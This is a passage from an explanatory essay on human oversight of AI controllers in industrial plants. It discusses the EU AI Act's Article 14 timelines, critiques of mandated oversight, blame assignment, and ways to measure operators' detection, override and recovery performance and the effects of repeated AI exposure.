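Point (b) is the weakest, because people who know they tend to trust a machine may go on trusting it. Point (e) requires more than a stop button. Cutting power to a controller is easy, but bringing a hot reactor to a safe state takes equipment that must be designed in advance. None of the five points addresses overlong night shifts or bonuses that discourage stoppages. Deployers have a separate duty to ensure that overseers are competent, which Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes as unchanged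 by the amendments.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed and no longer depend on when technical standards are ready. High-risk systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that retrains an older system will therefore have to judge whether retraining has significantly changed its design.

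*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that machinery is now handled differently because the AI Act and the machinery regulation might overlap. The Commission will write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Many learned controllers in process plants may fall outside Article 14 because of the exception for pure optimisation software whose failure would not endanger people. Under the 2026 regulation, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Neither criterion covers the risk that operators slowly lose the practice they need to run the column without the policy.

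### Duties that people cannot fulfil

Ben Green objected in 2022 to laws that require human oversight of government algorithms. After analysing 41 policy documents, he argued that there was little evidence that people could do what the policies asked, since they accept wrong outputs and override right ones. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse, because a flawed system looks acceptable once somebody is nominally in charge of it. Green proposed that institutions should have to justify a system, and produce evidence that people can oversee it, before they use it.

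Sterz and colleagues accept much of this criticism but consider the evidence mixed. In some studies, operators did catch automated systems' errors, and researchers have learned more about what helps them do so. In one promising method, the machine produces a set of answers that has, say, at least a 95 per cent chance of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the machine uses that answer. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This made decisions more accurate for certain tasks. But in up to one case in 20, the set omits the right answer, so a person limited to the set can't choose it.

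Such successes show that oversight can work, but Green wanted evidence about the particular system, and a result from one task is poor evidence about another. His objection is weaker for a plant with interlocks and an automatic shutdown, where the operator is not the only protection against a bad command. Regulators could also meet part of his objection if they applied Article 14 by asking for test results instead of a list of features. However, Gaube and colleagues warn that the legal requirements are hard to turn into testable criteria.

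In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone" after an accident. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the system and its designers, despite having had little control. Three Mile Island was one of her cases, although the President's Commission also blamed the plant's managers and the regulator.

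According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who lacks causal power, epistemic access or self-control is not morally responsible for the outcome, whatever their job title, but a company that had all three is responsible. People's feelings seem to follow a similar pattern. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

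Elish, however, was concerned with how other people assign blame, and an employer or a court may not share the operator's or the philosopher's view. Test results might protect operators better. If a company's own trials show that its crews detect only a third of faults of a certain type, the company can hardly blame one crew for missing one.

### Measuring retained control

How often operators intervene is the easiest figure to collect, but it is of little use on its own. The table shows four invented crews, each supervising 1,000 commands. A needless override counts as a wrong result.

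| Crew | Bad commands | Correct overrides | Needless overrides | Intervention rate | Wrong results left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 28 | 2 | 3% | 14 |
| B | 40 | 4 | 26 | 3% | 62 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5% | 2 |
| D | 40 | 4 | 1 | 0.5% | 37 |

The intervention rate alone does not show how well a crew oversees a system. Crews A and B intervene equally often, but B's interventions make the results worse than doing nothing would. Crews C and D both rarely intervene, C because engineers have improved the policy it oversees and D because it has stopped paying attention. A manager who rewarded a high rate would encourage harmful interventions like B's, and one who rewarded a low rate would encourage inattention like D's.

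Filling in such a table requires knowing which commands were bad, and during normal operation often nobody knows. Testers can solve this by planting faults. They might feed the display a false reading in a simulator, or have the controller recommend a harmful setting that an interlock would block. They should test plant faults and controller faults separately, since operators who are good at catching one kind may miss the other.

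Measuring an operator's detection rate precisely takes many planted faults. An operator who detects eight out of ten could have a true detection rate from about 44 to 97 per cent, while 80 out of 100 would narrow the range to about 71 to 87 per cent. But people who meet planted faults every hour start to look for them. At one a week, a single operator would need almost two years to meet 100. A company could pool results from 20 operators and finish in five weeks, but it would learn little about any one of them.

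Correct and needless overrides supply the two rates for the override calculation, and together they can also distinguish poor judgement from reluctance. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, and signal detection theory has a standard measure of how well a person tells bad outputs from good ones:

d′ = z(share of bad outputs overridden) − z(share of good outputs overridden)

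Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Suppose one operator overrides 84 per cent of bad commands and 16 per cent of good ones, and another overrides 50 per cent and 2.3 per cent. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they are equally good at telling bad commands from good ones, but the second needs stronger evidence before overriding. A manager's assurance that nobody will be punished for overriding a good command might address that difference, but more training in diagnosis would not.

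For overrides on the real plant, engineers can replay the rejected command in an accurate simulator to estimate what it would have done.

Recovery time runs from the start of a deviation until the process is back within safe limits. Operators have limited time to recover, so testers should report how many recoveries came too late as well as the average recovery time. For example, if eight recoveries take ten minutes each and two take an hour each, the average is 20 minutes. If 30 minutes are available, that average is within the limit even though one attempt in five failed.

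The last measure is how well the crew performs without the system. Testers switch the controller off, either in a simulator or, when it is safe, on the plant. They should record the crew's first attempt, because later ones benefit from practice, as they did in the start-up experiments.

### What repeated exposure does to a study

All these results can change as people get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects, illustrated below with invented detection rates.

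| Earlier work | Now without AI | Now with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Always without AI | 70% | 80% |
| Always with AI | 62% | 76% |

The immediate effect of giving AI to people who have never had it is 80 − 70 = +10 points. The habituation effect of getting used to it is 76 − 80 = −4. These add up to the global effect of using AI all the time instead of never, which is 76 − 70 = +6. The skilling effect compares people who are used to AI and then lose it with people who never had it, and is 62 − 70 = −8. A company that measured only the global effect would see an improvement and miss the loss of unaided performance.

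In a common study design, the same people have AI for some randomly chosen decisions and not for others. If occasional use changes people as much as constant use, they score 76 with AI and 62 without it, so the measured benefit is 14 points, more than twice the true global effect. The AI appears more useful partly because using it has made people worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that this had happened in the colonoscopy trials.

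Wang and Baiocchi recommend a design called a stepped double wedge, which divides people into four groups. The first group always has AI, and the second never does. People in the third group start using it at different times, while those in the fourth begin with it and lose it at different times. Comparing the groups gives all four effects without that bias, but the estimates are less precise for a given number of people. Researchers who want only the global effect can sometimes use fewer participants by comparing just the first two groups.

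This design is harder to use in a control room than in a clinic. It assumes that one person's use of AI does not affect another's decisions, but operators on a shift work together, so researchers would have to assign whole crews to groups. It also assumes that the algorithm stays the same, which rules out retraining during the study. A plant with five crews could barely fill the four groups, so several companies would probably have to pool their plants and agree to leave their controllers unchanged for months.
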